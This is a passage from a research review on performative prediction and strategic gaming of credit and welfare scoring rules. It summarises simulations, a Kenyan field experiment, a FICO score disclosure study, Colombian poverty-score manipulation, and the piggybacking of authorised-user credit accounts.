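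The loss that Perdomo and colleagues minimised penalises every number in the rule, so it has no free intercept. Once applicants have changed their features, the lender has to distort its weights to compensate, and applicants then respond to the new weights. This probably explains much of the instability at high values of ε.

Differences in how easily applicants can lower their credit use would be more damaging. Suppose one borrower uses 50 percent of her limit and another uses 40 percent of his. Her bank raises limits on request, so she gets down to 30 percent, while he can't lower his. She now looks safer, and adding a constant to both totals can't restore the order. If the people who can lower their use most easily are also the riskiest, low credit use could even become a sign of risk. The lender would have to give the feature less weight and would lose information it had before.

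### A response that destroys information

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, simulated a response of this more damaging kind. They wanted a convergence guarantee for neural networks, which the original theorem doesn't cover because their loss isn't convex in their weights. Their theorem lets the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights, but it requires that no rule produce combinations of features that are impossible under another rule. The uniform shift would break this requirement.

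Mofakhami and colleagues used the same Kaggle data and a small network with six hidden units. The lender refuses each applicant with a probability equal to the predicted default risk plus a constant δ. A refused applicant then takes on the changeable features of another applicant chosen at random, but keeps the same repayment outcome. The new features therefore have no relation to whether the refused applicant will repay. The researchers expect a stable network to rely less on changeable features and more on those that applicants can't change.

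The simulations set δ to 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The theorem guarantees that retraining a network ends near a stable rule if δ is above about 0.67, and the runs at 0.7 and 0.9 settled as predicted. However, δ is also the lowest possible chance of refusal, so at 0.9 the lender refuses at least nine applicants in ten whatever its model predicts. Most of the scrambling then happens under any rule, and retraining settles easily because the choice of rule makes little difference to the data.

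### Estimating the response instead of assuming it

*Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues, 2025) shows that a lender can make large errors if it misjudges what it costs applicants to change their features. In the paper's example, a linear formula predicts a numerical outcome, and applicants shift their features to raise the prediction. Suppose there is one feature, its true weight is 1, and the lender thinks changes cost ten times as much as they do. The lender will choose a weight of about 0.59, and its average squared error will be about 12.3 above the unavoidable minimum. If it ignored the feature and predicted the average outcome for everyone, its error would be only 1 above the minimum.

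This example also has no intercept. Every applicant moves by the same amount, so a lender with a free intercept could subtract the shift and lose nothing. The example shows that a wrong cost estimate can be disastrous for a particular kind of formula, but most lenders could avoid using such a formula.

To estimate the costs, Bracale and colleagues compare the distribution of features before and after a lender publishes a rule. In the simplest case, if a rule gives a feature a weight of 0.5 and the feature's average rises by 0.2 standard deviations, the response strength is 0.4. More generally, they search for the cost function under which best responses would turn the first distribution into the second. The lender can do this without tracking individuals, but it must know what applicants gain from a better score and assume that costs take a certain mathematical form. It needs some assumption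 of this kind because data from a few published rules can show only the costs of the changes that applicants actually made.

They tested the method on the Kaggle data with simulated responses. Using 200 records from before the rule and 200 from after, they recovered the cost of changing credit use fairly accurately. When they gave the method the wrong formula for applicants' gains, its cost estimates were wrong but it still predicted the responses well. Its predictions were less accurate for rules that rewarded the feature much more strongly than the rule used for estimation. In a second test with three features, a lender using the estimated responses approached the best possible classifier after publishing fewer rules than a lender that only adjusted its weights after each round. The simulated applicants' costs in this test had exactly the form the method assumes, which real applicants'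 costs may not.

### Data that change for other reasons

A lender using this method would attribute the whole difference between the two distributions to its rule, so it would misjudge the response if a recession raised card balances in the meantime. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models data in which, each round, a share α comes from a source that the rule doesn't affect and the rest comes from people who respond to the rule.

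When a share α of the training data comes from outside, each round's correction during retraining is multiplied by 1 − α. If half the data come from outside, applicants can therefore respond twice as strongly before the convergence guarantee fails. But the outside data may also change over time, which would change the stable rule.

Lee and Zrnic ran 2,000 rounds of retraining on a different data set of 30,000 credit card holders, with a response strength of 0.1. They added up how much worse the lender did in each round than it would have done with the stable rule for that round. When the outside source changed at random every round, the lender did better the faster that source's share of the data shrank. When the source stayed fixed, the lender did best if all the data came from it.

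The simulated behaviour is less realistic than the data. Lee and Zrnic let applicants change 11 features, including their history of overdue payments, although a borrower can't undo a late payment. They also multiplied each person's features by the outcome, coded as +1 or −1, before adding the response. Taken literally, this moves people who default and people who repay in opposite directions, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart, whereas gaming usually makes them harder to tell apart.

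### Lenders who see only the loans they grant

The lenders in these simulations all learn whether the people they refuse would have repaid, which a real lender can't. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on accepted applicants alone can go wrong even if nobody responds to the rule.

Their example can be recast as a loan. Everyone repays, but only one applicant in ten has a steady job. The lender's rule has no intercept, only a single nonnegative weight on having a job. With full data, the best weight is zero. A lender that approves only people with jobs sees them all repay and raises the weight to its maximum. The rule is unusually crude, but a lender with a better one could make the same mistake, because it would still have no repayment data on the people it rejects.

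Valdrighi and colleagues then simulated 100,000 people, using credit scores and repayment rates from the Federal Reserve's 2007 report. After each decision, a formula updates the person's score, so people don't choose a response. The score rises if the chance of repayment is above one half and falls if it is below, and the change is larger for people whom the lender rates more highly. In the main test, the change can reach 25 points on a 100-point scale.

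Their method puts upper and lower limits on each refused applicant's chance of repaying, based on how similar accepted applicants did, and fits the rule to roughly the worst case within those limits. After 400 rounds, the rule was 0.212 away from the stable rule that a lender with complete data would reach. That was closer than any of four alternatives, including retraining on accepted applicants only.

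To calculate the limits, a lender must know how quickly the chance of repayment can change from one applicant to a similar one. Valdrighi and colleagues gave their lender the true figure, 0.15, in the main test, but a real lender can't get it from accepted applicants alone. When the researchers estimated it from 2,000 applicants accepted at random, they got 0.287, and the distance from the stable rule grew to 0.363. The average prediction loss rose by only 0.001. To collect that sample, however, the lender would have had to make 2,000 loans without regard to risk.

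### Lending over the long run

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) models a different response, whether people apply at all. It simulates 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting data from a US income survey instead of credit records. Each approval temporarily makes others in the same group more likely to apply, and people in wealthier groups apply more often. Borrowers who repay become wealthier.

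Palit and colleagues compared lenders that learn by trial and error. Some ignore the effect of their decisions on future applications and others take it into account. They gave some lenders a fairness goal in addition to profit, either approving creditworthy men and women at equal rates or keeping the two groups' average wealth equal. The table shows average results at the end of 10 runs.

| Lender's goal | Allows for changes in applications | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap between men and women | Men's wealth gain relative to women's |
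|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | No | 1.09 | 3,138 | 10.4 |
| Profit only | Yes | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.7 |
| Profit and equal approval rates | Yes | 7.44 | 1,087 | 4.0 |
| Profit and equal wealth | Yes | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

The lender that ignored its effect on applications ended up approving almost everyone and made much less money. Requiring equal approval rates hardly changed the result, because men started out wealthier and applied about four times as often as women. The lender could meet that requirement while fewer and fewer women applied. Pursuing equal wealth nearly closed the gap between men and women but reduced profit by about a third.

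This result depends on what happens after a default. In Eutopia, a borrower who defaults keeps the same wealth, so a loan can only help the borrower. In the simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, lending to someone who will probably default lowers that person's score. If defaults also hurt borrowers in Eutopia, a lender that lends generously to equalise wealth would look worse.

### What the credit records can't decide

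These simulations are useful for testing algorithms under an assumed borrower response. They show whether retraining converges, how much a lender loses by misjudging the response, and which fairness goals fail. They can't show whether borrowers actually respond that way. Palit and colleagues point out that standard credit data sets are snapshots taken under a single lending rule. Researchers add the response afterwards, so the data fit a uniform shift, random swapping and no response at all equally well.

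Records of the same people before and after a rule change could distinguish these responses. Under the uniform shift, borrowers who are sure of approval change their credit use as much as those who narrowly miss it. Under random swapping, only the records of refused applicants change, and many get worse. If costs differ between applicants, people who started with similar records end up with different ones.

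## Field experiments in which people learned the rule or their score

In the credit simulations, researchers chose how strongly borrowers respond to a decision rule. Two randomized experiments measured real responses. In Kenya, researchers paid people according to formulas, showed some of them the formula, and recorded how they changed their phone use. In the United States, a student-loan company invited borrowers to check their credit scores, and researchers followed their credit records for two years.

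### An app modelled on digital lenders

Digital lenders in Kenya compute credit scores from data on how people use their phones. About 27 percent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan at the time of the experiment. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that collected the same sort of data from 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The app recorded more than 1,000 features, such as when people called and texted, which apps they used and how they charged their phones.

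Because financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, the app paid participants cash each week, in amounts similar to a typical digital loan of about $5. In the main part of the experiment, the payment depended on what a formula predicted about the participant, such as a high income. Participants had nothing to repay and did not face refusal, so the experiment measures how people respond to a formula that sets their payment, but not how borrowers repay.

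In each participant's first week, the app paid the same amount however the person used the phone. These baseline weeks show how people use their phones when their pay doesn't depend on it. In those weeks, ten features of calls and texts together explained only 2.6 percent of the variation in monthly income, which reduces the typical prediction error by about 1.3 percent compared with guessing the average for everyone. Björkegren and colleagues think the prediction was weak because they observed a small and fairly uniform group for a short time.

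### What it costs to change a habit

In later weeks, the app rewarded or penalised single behaviours. One participant might receive 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, and another might lose 3 shillings for each call received during working hours. The researchers assigned the behaviour and the amount at random, so any average difference from the baseline weeks was a response to the incentive.

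Like the designers of the first credit simulator, the researchers assume that changing a behaviour by an amount d costs the participant ½cd². Someone who earns β for each extra unit will therefore change the behaviour by β/c. The simulator's designers had to assume the response strength, which is 1/c here, but the researchers could estimate c by comparing the random payments with the changes in behaviour they produced.

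For texts sent, c was about 0.035, so paying one cent a text produces about 29 more texts a week. For calls made, c was 0.48, so paying one cent a call produces about two more calls. Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, and participants hardly changed the average length of their calls. Responses grew roughly in proportion to the payment, as the formula predicts, but people responded less to penalties than to rewards.

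Participants also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, with those at the 90th percentile finding it about twice as easy as those at the 10th. Participants who called their own technical skills advanced found it only 9 percent easier on average, so most of the difference came from causes the researchers couldn't observe.

An institution that can't run such an experiment might ask people to guess how applicants would respond. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online workers, how much Kenyans would change various behaviours for a given payment. The guesses correlated only 0.30 with the measured costs of changing those behaviours. In simulations, a formula built on the guesses still predicted income better than an ordinary formula did, and it predicted scores on a reasoning test about as well.

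### A formula that allows for the response

Ordinary regression chooses a constant α and a weight β to minimise the average of (y − α − βx)². Here x is the recorded behaviour, and y is the right decision, which in Kenya was the payment the researchers would have made if they had known the person's true income. The robust estimator replaces x with the behaviour that the formula itself will produce:

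minimise the average of [yᵢ − α − β(xᵢ + β/cᵢ)]²

For person i, xᵢ is their behaviour when nothing depends on it, and cᵢ is their cost of changing it. The weight β appears twice because it both scores the behaviour and changes it. With several behaviours, β becomes a list of weights and cᵢ a table of costs. The institution doesn't know each applicant's cost, so it averages over the costs it found in the experiment. If the assumptions about behaviour are right, the result is the performatively optimal rule among formulas of this type.

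As in the credit simulations, the constant α can offset a shift that is the same for everyone, so predictions get worse because people shift by different amounts. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 and a true weight of 1. Half the applicants can't change it, and the other half raise it by 2 for each unit of weight the rule gives it. The two halves have the same average outcomes.

Ordinary regression gives the feature a weight of 1, so half the applicants gain 2 meaningless points. Even if the institution then corrects the constant, it scores half the applicants 1 point too high and the other half 1 point too low. Its average squared error is 1 above the unavoidable minimum, no better than ignoring the feature. The robust weight is about 0.59, and its error is about 0.29 above the minimum. This lower weight uses less of the information in the feature but gives people less reason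 to change it.

If people who can easily change a behaviour also tend to have better outcomes, their response helps predict those outcomes, and the estimator can raise the weight on that behaviour instead of lowering it.

### Why refitting can alternate between bad rules

Björkegren and colleagues use a simulated population of 10,000 people to compare their estimator with retraining. The outcome depends almost entirely on the first of three features, which is also the easiest to change. A random half of the people can change every feature ten times as easily as the other half can. The errors below are average squared errors.

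| Formula | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Weight on feature 3 | Error on the data used to fit it | Error once people respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 3.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Second fit | −0.02 | 2.84 | −2.34 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Third fit | 3.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Fourth fit | −0.02 | 2.84 | −2.34 | 1.89 | 1,488 |
| Robust | 0.29 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

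Under the first formula, people who can change easily raise feature 1 by about 30 standard deviations, while the others raise it by 3. Feature 1 now mostly reflects who can change easily, so the second fit gives it almost no weight and predicts the outcome from features 2 and 3, which are correlated with feature 1 and which people had little reason to change under the first formula. Under the second formula, people change features 2 and 3 and leave feature 1 alone. Feature 1 becomes a good predictor again, and the third fit returns to the first formula. The formulas were still alternating after 1,000 rounds.

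Each new formula predicts very well on the data used to fit it, so the institution gets no warning before deploying it. The robust formula has a larger error on the original data, but that error hardly changes when people respond. It is still not a very good predictor, because its error is only about a third lower than the error of about 10 from predicting the average outcome for everyone.

Changes of 30 standard deviations aren't realistic, and the example shows how the alternation works rather than how much damage to expect. When the researchers simulated retraining with the costs they had measured in Kenya, the retrained formula came close to the robust formula's accuracy after about four rounds and then got worse. The later decline was small for income, but for the reasoning test the formula eventually did worse than one that was never retrained.

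### What happened when participants saw the formula

In the last phase, which ended in January 2020, the app set weekly challenges. In one, it offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed that they were high earners. Others concerned traits such as marital status or performance on the reasoning test. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an ordinary or a robust formula, each using at most three behaviours. The ordinary formulas came from LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. The researchers also randomly chose who would see the formula and a calculator showing what different behaviour would earn. The rest learned only the trait and the maximum reward.

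For income, the ordinary formula paid about $3.01, plus 0.6 cents for each call made and a little for each text received, minus 0.4 cents for each text sent. The robust formula paid slightly less for calls, deducted only 0.1 cents for each text sent, and used evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change, in place of texts received. These incentives were small, since ten extra calls earned about 6 cents under the ordinary formula.

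Participants who couldn't see the formula often guessed wrong about which behaviour it rewarded. Across all the challenges, 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction that earned more, compared with 75.4 percent among those who saw the formula. Most of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers measured how far each payment was from the payment due for the person's true trait. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) across all the traits.

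| Formula | Baseline weeks | Formula hidden | Formula shown, predicted | Formula shown, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.66 | $3.78 | $7.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.74 | $3.71 | $4.02 | $4.13 |

Showing people the ordinary formula raised its error by 23 percent. Publishing a robust formula instead of keeping an ordinary one secret would raise error by only 9.3 percent, with a standard error of 4.2 points. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, put this increase at about 8 percent. Compared with a hidden robust formula, the increase is about 11 percent.

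Among published formulas, the robust ones had 11 percent less error than the ordinary ones (p = 0.021). For income alone, the gap was 5 percent, which could easily be due to chance, as only about 80 people saw each formula.

The model predicted the loss from publishing a robust formula well, estimating it at 9.8 percent from data collected before anyone had seen such a formula, but it greatly overestimated the damage to ordinary formulas. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding formulas that are easy to game, and doesn't need to predict exactly how much people will game them. The differences between people mattered most. When the researchers removed the unexplained ones from their model, it ranked the published formulas no better than assuming that nobody responds would.

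The 23 percent figure probably overstates the harm disclosure does to a typical formula. In an appendix dated August 2026, Björkegren and colleagues say they favoured traits for which the ordinary and robust formulas differed, and that such traits tend to be more sensitive to gaming. The appendix also reports results for participants whom the app had never paid for any behaviour in the formula they faced. For them, the ordinary formula's error was $5.12 when hidden and $4.68 when shown, and the robust formula's was $4.41 when hidden and $4.11 when shown. Disclosure seems to have done no harm in this group, although the errors for hidden formulas are imprecise. The robust formula had the smaller error whether hidden or shown. The evidence that the robust formula is more accurate when published is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much publishing a formula increases its error.

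All the measured responses count as gaming, because making more calls in a week can't raise the income a participant reported before the experiment began.

### Borrowers who looked up their FICO scores

In June 2015 the US student-loan company Sallie Mae began showing borrowers their FICO scores on its website, with two of the main reasons for each score. Few would have noticed without being told. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, used this launch for an experiment with 406,994 borrowers, whose average age was 25 and average score 674. The company randomly chose about 90 percent of them to receive quarterly emails saying that a new score was available, without giving the score. The rest got no emails but could still look up their scores.

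By the end of the second year, 31 percent of the borrowers who were sent emails had looked up their score on the site, compared with 19 percent of the others. The emails had a small but measurable effect on borrowers' finances. After one year, 17.5 percent of the borrowers without emails had recently been at least 30 days late on some account. The emails lowered this share by 0.7 percentage points and raised the average score by 0.7 points. They also moved about 0.4 percent of borrowers above 620, a common threshold for mortgages.

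Most borrowers in the email group never looked at their score, so these averages understate the effect on those who did. About 8 percent of borrowers looked during the first year only because of the emails. If the emails worked only by getting these people to look, seeing the score page lowered their risk of a late payment by 9 percentage points and raised their scores by 8 points. The researchers found no difference between three versions of the email, one of which stressed the economic consequences of a low score. But all three came from a lender, and any email from a lender might remind people to pay their bills.

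The effect doesn't seem to depend on repeated reminders. A separate group of 37,393 borrowers received emails for only three quarters. A year after the emails stopped, their payments and scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of borrowers who still received them. This would make sense if people made one lasting change, such as setting up automatic payments. The effect on late payments peaked after 12 to 15 months and was no longer statistically significant after two years, while the effect on scores stayed fairly steady.

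In a survey that 3,511 of the borrowers completed, those who had been sent emails were 7 percentage points more likely to know roughly what their score was, and fewer overestimated it. They were no better at identifying which behaviours help or hurt a score, but for all but one behaviour on the list, more than 90 percent of those without emails already answered correctly. The emails also reduced late payments among borrowers whose score page didn't mention late payments as a reason for their score.

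### Gaming or improvement

Most of the evidence from the FICO experiment suggests that borrowers improved rather than gamed the score. A borrower who stops paying late has changed the behaviour that the score is meant to predict. The emails had no significant effect on how much of their credit limit borrowers used, which would have been a natural target for gaming. Borrowers opened slightly more credit accounts, but this effect disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

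Homonoff and colleagues saw only what lenders report to credit bureaus. They note that some borrowers may have put bills that affect their score ahead of other needs, such as saving. A borrower who skips the rent to pay a credit card on time has a better credit record but isn't in better financial shape. The card lender might still be satisfied, but a landlord who uses the score to judge tenants would be misled.

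Lenders could test whether the emails made borrowers safer by comparing people with the same score who had and hadn't received them. The two groups should later default at the same rate if the gains were real improvement, but the emailed group would default more often if only their scores had improved. The reported results don't include this comparison. The score gain outlasted the measurable drop in late payments, but that doesn't settle the question, because a late payment stays on a credit record for up to seven years. Borrowers who avoided one in the first year would keep the benefit even if they later paid no more reliably than anyone else.

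In either case, the data lenders rely on barely changed. The 0.7-point gain was smaller than the 1.1 points associated with an extra year of credit history in the same sample. The Kenyan participants received the exact formula and a calculator, and could earn money within days, whereas the American borrowers received their score and two reasons for it, much like the limited explanations that US law requires after a refusal. Together, the experiments suggest that the response depends heavily on what an institution discloses, although they differ in too many other ways to isolate that effect.

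### When hiding the rule hurts the institution

In the full Kenyan results, payments were more accurate when the formula was hidden, whether it was ordinary or robust. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that secrecy can also reduce accuracy. In its model, a lender designs a robust rule on the assumption that applicants know it, but then keeps it secret. Applicants estimate the rule from past cases, such as their friends' applications and the lender's decisions on them, and respond to their estimate. The "price of opacity" is the lender's error rate when the rule is secret minus its error rate when applicants know it. If the price is positive, the lender would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

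Hiding a cutoff can cause many wrong decisions, as it does at the hypothetical college whose applicants will buy up to 20 points of useless coaching. If the college publishes a cutoff of 80, it admits almost exactly the qualified applicants, who start at 60 or more. If it hides the cutoff and applicants believe it is 79, everyone who starts between 59 and 79 buys just enough coaching to reach 79, and the college rejects them all. It also rejects those who start between 79 and 80, who thought they didn't need coaching. A fifth of the college's decisions are then wrong, because it rejects every qualified applicant who started below 80.

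The applicants were wrong about only the 1 percent of scores between 79 and 80, but their mistake affects many people because applicants who respond to a cutoff gather right at it. The opposite mistake does much less harm. If applicants believe the cutoff is 81, only those who start between 60 and 61 give up, and 1 percent of decisions are wrong.

Hiding the cutoff can help a college that hasn't allowed for gaming. If the college publishes a cutoff of 60, a fifth of its decisions are wrong. If it hides the cutoff and applicants believe it is 59, unqualified applicants game their scores up to 59 and are rejected. Every decision is then right, so the price of opacity is negative.

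Ghalme and colleagues prove a general condition under which hiding the rule increases the college's mistakes. Some applicants would get a different decision if they responded to the true rule instead of their estimate of it. Secrecy corrects the college's mistakes about some of these people and creates mistakes about the others. It can't correct more mistakes than the published rule makes, so if the group's share of applicants is more than twice the published rule's error rate, secrecy creates more mistakes than it corrects. With the cutoff at 80, the group is 20 percent of applicants and the published rule makes almost no mistakes, so the condition holds. With the cutoff at 60, the published rule is wrong about 20 percent of applicants, and the condition fails. An institution therefore has more to lose from hiding its rule if it has made the rule robust.

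The Kenyan results are consistent with this, because the app had no cutoff. The payment rose or fell gradually with each call and text, so a participant who misjudged the formula lost a few cents rather than the whole reward. A lender that only approves or refuses loans is more like the college, because it uses a cutoff. Ghalme and colleagues also applied their model to a large set of loan requests and found that the price of opacity could be large. Secrecy most harmed applicants with few social connections, who have fewer cases to learn from. The model generated these applicants' responses, as in the credit simulations.

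Uncertainty about a formula doesn't always reduce gaming. Björkegren and colleagues point out that someone who cares only about average earnings will make as many extra calls if they think each call is equally likely to earn nothing or 2 cents as if they know it earns 1 cent. Hiding the formula reduces gaming if people dislike the risk, or if they underestimate what a behaviour earns or are wrong about whether it raises or lowers their payment, as many participants in Kenya were.

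Secret scoring rules also leak, often to only some applicants. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out how an African phone lender approved loans, then took $30,000 from it in one day. In Germany, volunteers pooled their credit records to try to reconstruct the SCHUFA score. Björkegren and colleagues also note that people in Colombia manipulated a poverty score after local officials learned how it worked.

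A partial leak can be worse for the institution than publishing the rule. If everyone could raise a feature by 2 points but only half knew that it counts, the error would be 1 above the minimum, the same as in the example where only half could raise it, because the institution can't tell who has done so. If it published the rule, everyone would raise the feature by 2, and the institution could subtract 2 from every score and lose nothing. This works only if applicants find it about equally easy to change the feature. If the people who learn a secret rule are also those who find it easiest to game, publishing it would lead others to change their features by smaller amounts, and part of the error would remain.

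If an institution knew what its applicants believed, it could design a rule for those beliefs, and Ghalme and colleagues show that the standard methods extend to this case. It would first have to measure the beliefs, for example with surveys or by varying what it tells people, as the researchers did in Kenya.

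## Credit scores and a published poverty score in operation

Researchers who study a system already in use usually have only its records, without the randomly chosen comparison group that the Kenyan app experiment had. To show that a decision rule has degraded the data it relies on, they need evidence that people knew the rule, that people changed the records because of it, and that the rule then predicted worse. Most studies of credit scoring provide evidence of only one or two of these. The fullest evidence comes from a welfare programme in Colombia.

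### A formula in the hands of local officials

In the early 1990s the Colombian government began to interview and score poor households to direct benefits to those most in need, under a system known by its Spanish acronym, SISBEN. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people in urban areas, whom municipalities interviewed between 1994 and 2003. Each family received a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on its answers about utilities, housing, schooling and household members, including their income. An urban family with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance, the main benefit that depended on the score.

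The national government wrote the questionnaire and the software that computed the score, but municipal staff conducted the interviews and processed the answers. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, the number of people at each score dropped abruptly just above 47, and this drop grew until 2003. Before 1998, any drop was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

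Economists treat this bunching as a sign of manipulation because living conditions vary gradually. A family that scores 47 is hardly different from one that scores 48, so without manipulation the two scores should be about equally common. Camacho and Conover measured the drop in each municipality by subtracting the share of interviews in the three points above the cutoff from the share in the three points below, then dividing by three. If 9 percent of a town's interviews fell just below the cutoff and 6 percent just above, the measure would be 1 percentage point.

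The researchers checked several explanations for the drop other than manipulation. The formula might produce some scores more often than others, but they counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no break at 47. Colombia's 1999 recession might have made more families poor. But when the researchers applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose respondents had nothing to gain from a low score, the distribution was smooth at 47. Municipalities might also have interviewed their richer neighbourhoods first and the poorer ones later. But the mix of neighbourhoods stayed roughly constant, and poorer families would have moved the whole distribution towards lower scores without cutting it off at one score.

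The records also suggest that staff who handled the interviews made some of the changes. When the researchers recomputed the scores from the recorded answers, most of them matched, so in most places someone had changed the answers and let the software calculate the score. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others interviewed in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97 percent scored below 47, compared with half of the people in the 1993 survey, and 91 percent were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31. Neighbours copying each other's answers could not explain why the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry person handled them all.

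As with the New York exams, the people who recorded the data could set a score exactly. They had no need to stop just below the cutoff, as the 45,000 scores of 31 show, so the bunching at 47 can understate how much manipulation took place.

Camacho and Conover think local politicians lowered scores to win votes. Mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party or run for another office later. In the six months before a mayoral election, the drop at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous election had been closer, by 0.18 standard deviations for each standard deviation of closeness. There was no such relationship in the preceding six months or in the same months of the year before. The drop was slightly smaller where there were more community organisations or newspaper readers to keep watch. Before officials had the formula, when many people thought an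 interview was enough to qualify, interviews surged around elections instead.

The study gives strong evidence that officials responded, and the timing links their response to the release of the formula. Some doubt remains about the cause because the formula was released nationwide, leaving no municipalities without it for comparison. The public was also learning in those years that benefits depended on a low score, which made a lowered score more valuable to voters.

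By a rough calculation, manipulation changed the scores of about three million people, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified, at a cost of about 7 percent of the health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover acknowledge that if the people who gained were in need, the manipulation would have helped the right families and the fault would lie with the formula. But an official who lowers scores in return for political support has little reason to choose people by need.

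Colombia responded with a second version of the system, begun in 2003, that had a new questionnaire and a secret formula. The government also restricted interviews and the award of benefits before elections in some municipalities. Individuals still manipulated the second version, according to work by Bottia, Cardona and Medina (2008) that Camacho and Conover cite. The Colombian digital rights organisation Karisma reports that, for a later version, the planning department changed the algorithm to predict a household's capacity to earn income and set up a system to check people's answers against 34 public and private databases. Such checks make answers harder to fake whether or not applicants know how the formula weights them.

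People can also respond without knowing a formula, because the purpose of some questions is obvious. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study by Banerjee and colleagues (2018) in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census made people under-report ownership by 16 percent in a follow-up survey.

### Renting someone else's credit history

A credit applicant who wants a better record usually has to change what lenders report. For years, the easiest way to do so was to become an authorised user on another person's card, which added that account's history to the applicant's record. In the US, an authorised user may use the account but isn't liable for the debt. Federal rules from the 1970s require lenders to report and consider such accounts when the user is the holder's spouse. Regulators wanted to help married women, whose joint accounts often appeared under their husbands'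 names alone.

Credit files don't show which authorised users are spouses, so scoring companies traditionally counted every authorised-user account in full, including the years before the user joined. Around 2007, other companies began selling authorised-user status as "piggybacking". The customer paid a fee, part of which went to a stranger with a good credit record who added the customer to a card account. The customer received neither the card nor its number, so this was gaming in the strict sense.

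Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, estimated how much a customer could gain, using a scoring model that they and other Federal Reserve staff had built from 2003 records. They took the records of 232,467 people and added to each an account open since March 1987, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. Few real accounts would look so good, so the results are close to an upper bound. Scores in this version of the model are percentiles, so a person with a score of 25 ranks above a quarter of the population.

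| Number of other accounts on the record | Average score before | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 44.6 | 19.4 |
| 3 to 5 | 42.8 | 9.6 |
| 6 to 10 | 48.1 | 6.0 |
| More than 10 | 53.7 | 3.5 |

The average gain was 6.9 points. People whose oldest account was less than two years old gained most, an average of 22.4 points. More than a quarter of people with subprime scores, the lowest of lenders' usual categories, moved up to near-prime or better, as did about half of subprime borrowers with two or fewer accounts. Only 7.9 percent of subprime borrowers with two or more recent delinquencies moved up to near-prime. A rented account therefore helps people with short credit histories much more than people with recent delinquencies.

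FICO's own simulations gave a similar result for borrowers with bad records. For a case that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, brought against a credit repair company, FICO tested the claim that rented accounts could lift low scores into the 700s. Adding clean, established accounts to low-scoring reports rarely raised scores that far within a short time.

Avery and colleagues also tested whether authorised user accounts help a lender predict repayment. They refitted their model without these accounts and compared both versions on accounts people opened in the following six months. At the cutoff where good and bad borrowers differ most, the full model separated them by 57.1 percentage points and the reduced one by 57.0. Authorised user accounts improved prediction more for people with short or thin records. An authorised user often shares a household with the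 card holder, so one person's record gives some information about the other's finances.

The test used records from 2003, before the paid trade appeared, when nearly all of these accounts presumably reflected a real relationship. It shows what a lender would lose by ignoring authorised user accounts, but not how much rented accounts had damaged predictions. Avery and colleagues did not measure how many people bought access to accounts, which they think is difficult or impossible with the credit bureaus' data. They mention a 2007 study by the rating agency Fitch that found authorised user accounts on the records of high-scoring borrowers who had defaulted on mortgages. But over a third of the people Avery and colleagues studied had at least one authorised user account, so the Fitch finding doesn't show that the defaulters had paid for theirs.

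The evidence on piggybacking shows that sellers and buyers knew the rule and that a purchase could raise a score substantially. The number of people who responded and the effect on lenders' predictions remain unknown.

### How FICO changed its formula

In June 2007, without waiting for those numbers, Fair Isaac (now FICO) announced that FICO 08, the next version of its score, would ignore authorised user accounts because credit repair services were selling card histories to applicants. American Banker's *Fair Isaac To Keep Authorized Card Account Users In FICO 08* reported the following year that the company had reversed this decision. Some lenders had told it that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act required them to support authorised users, especially when calculating spouses' scores.

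Fair Isaac said it could count authorised-user accounts while reducing the effect of tampering, and estimated that more than 50 million Americans were legitimate authorised users. Avery and colleagues describe the result as a lower weight on these accounts. In American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update*, a company representative said that the new method drastically reduced the scope for manipulation but did not remove it, because no one could tell whether an authorised user was a relative or a stranger. VantageScore had never counted these accounts.

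FICO's solution resembles the robust formula in the Kenyan experiment, which gave less weight to behaviours that were easy to change. The companies relied on judgment and did not measure how hard it is for applicants to respond, and FICO could not legally use the simplest option.

Ignoring authorised user accounts can also lower the scores of people who never bought one. When Avery and colleagues refitted their model without these accounts, people who had them and no more than two other accounts lost 5.2 points on average, compared with 0.3 points for everyone with authorised user accounts. A lender that protects itself by ignoring a feature shifts part of the burden onto honest applicants with little else on their record, much as the college did when it raised its cutoff to 80.

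### Records that borrowers add themselves

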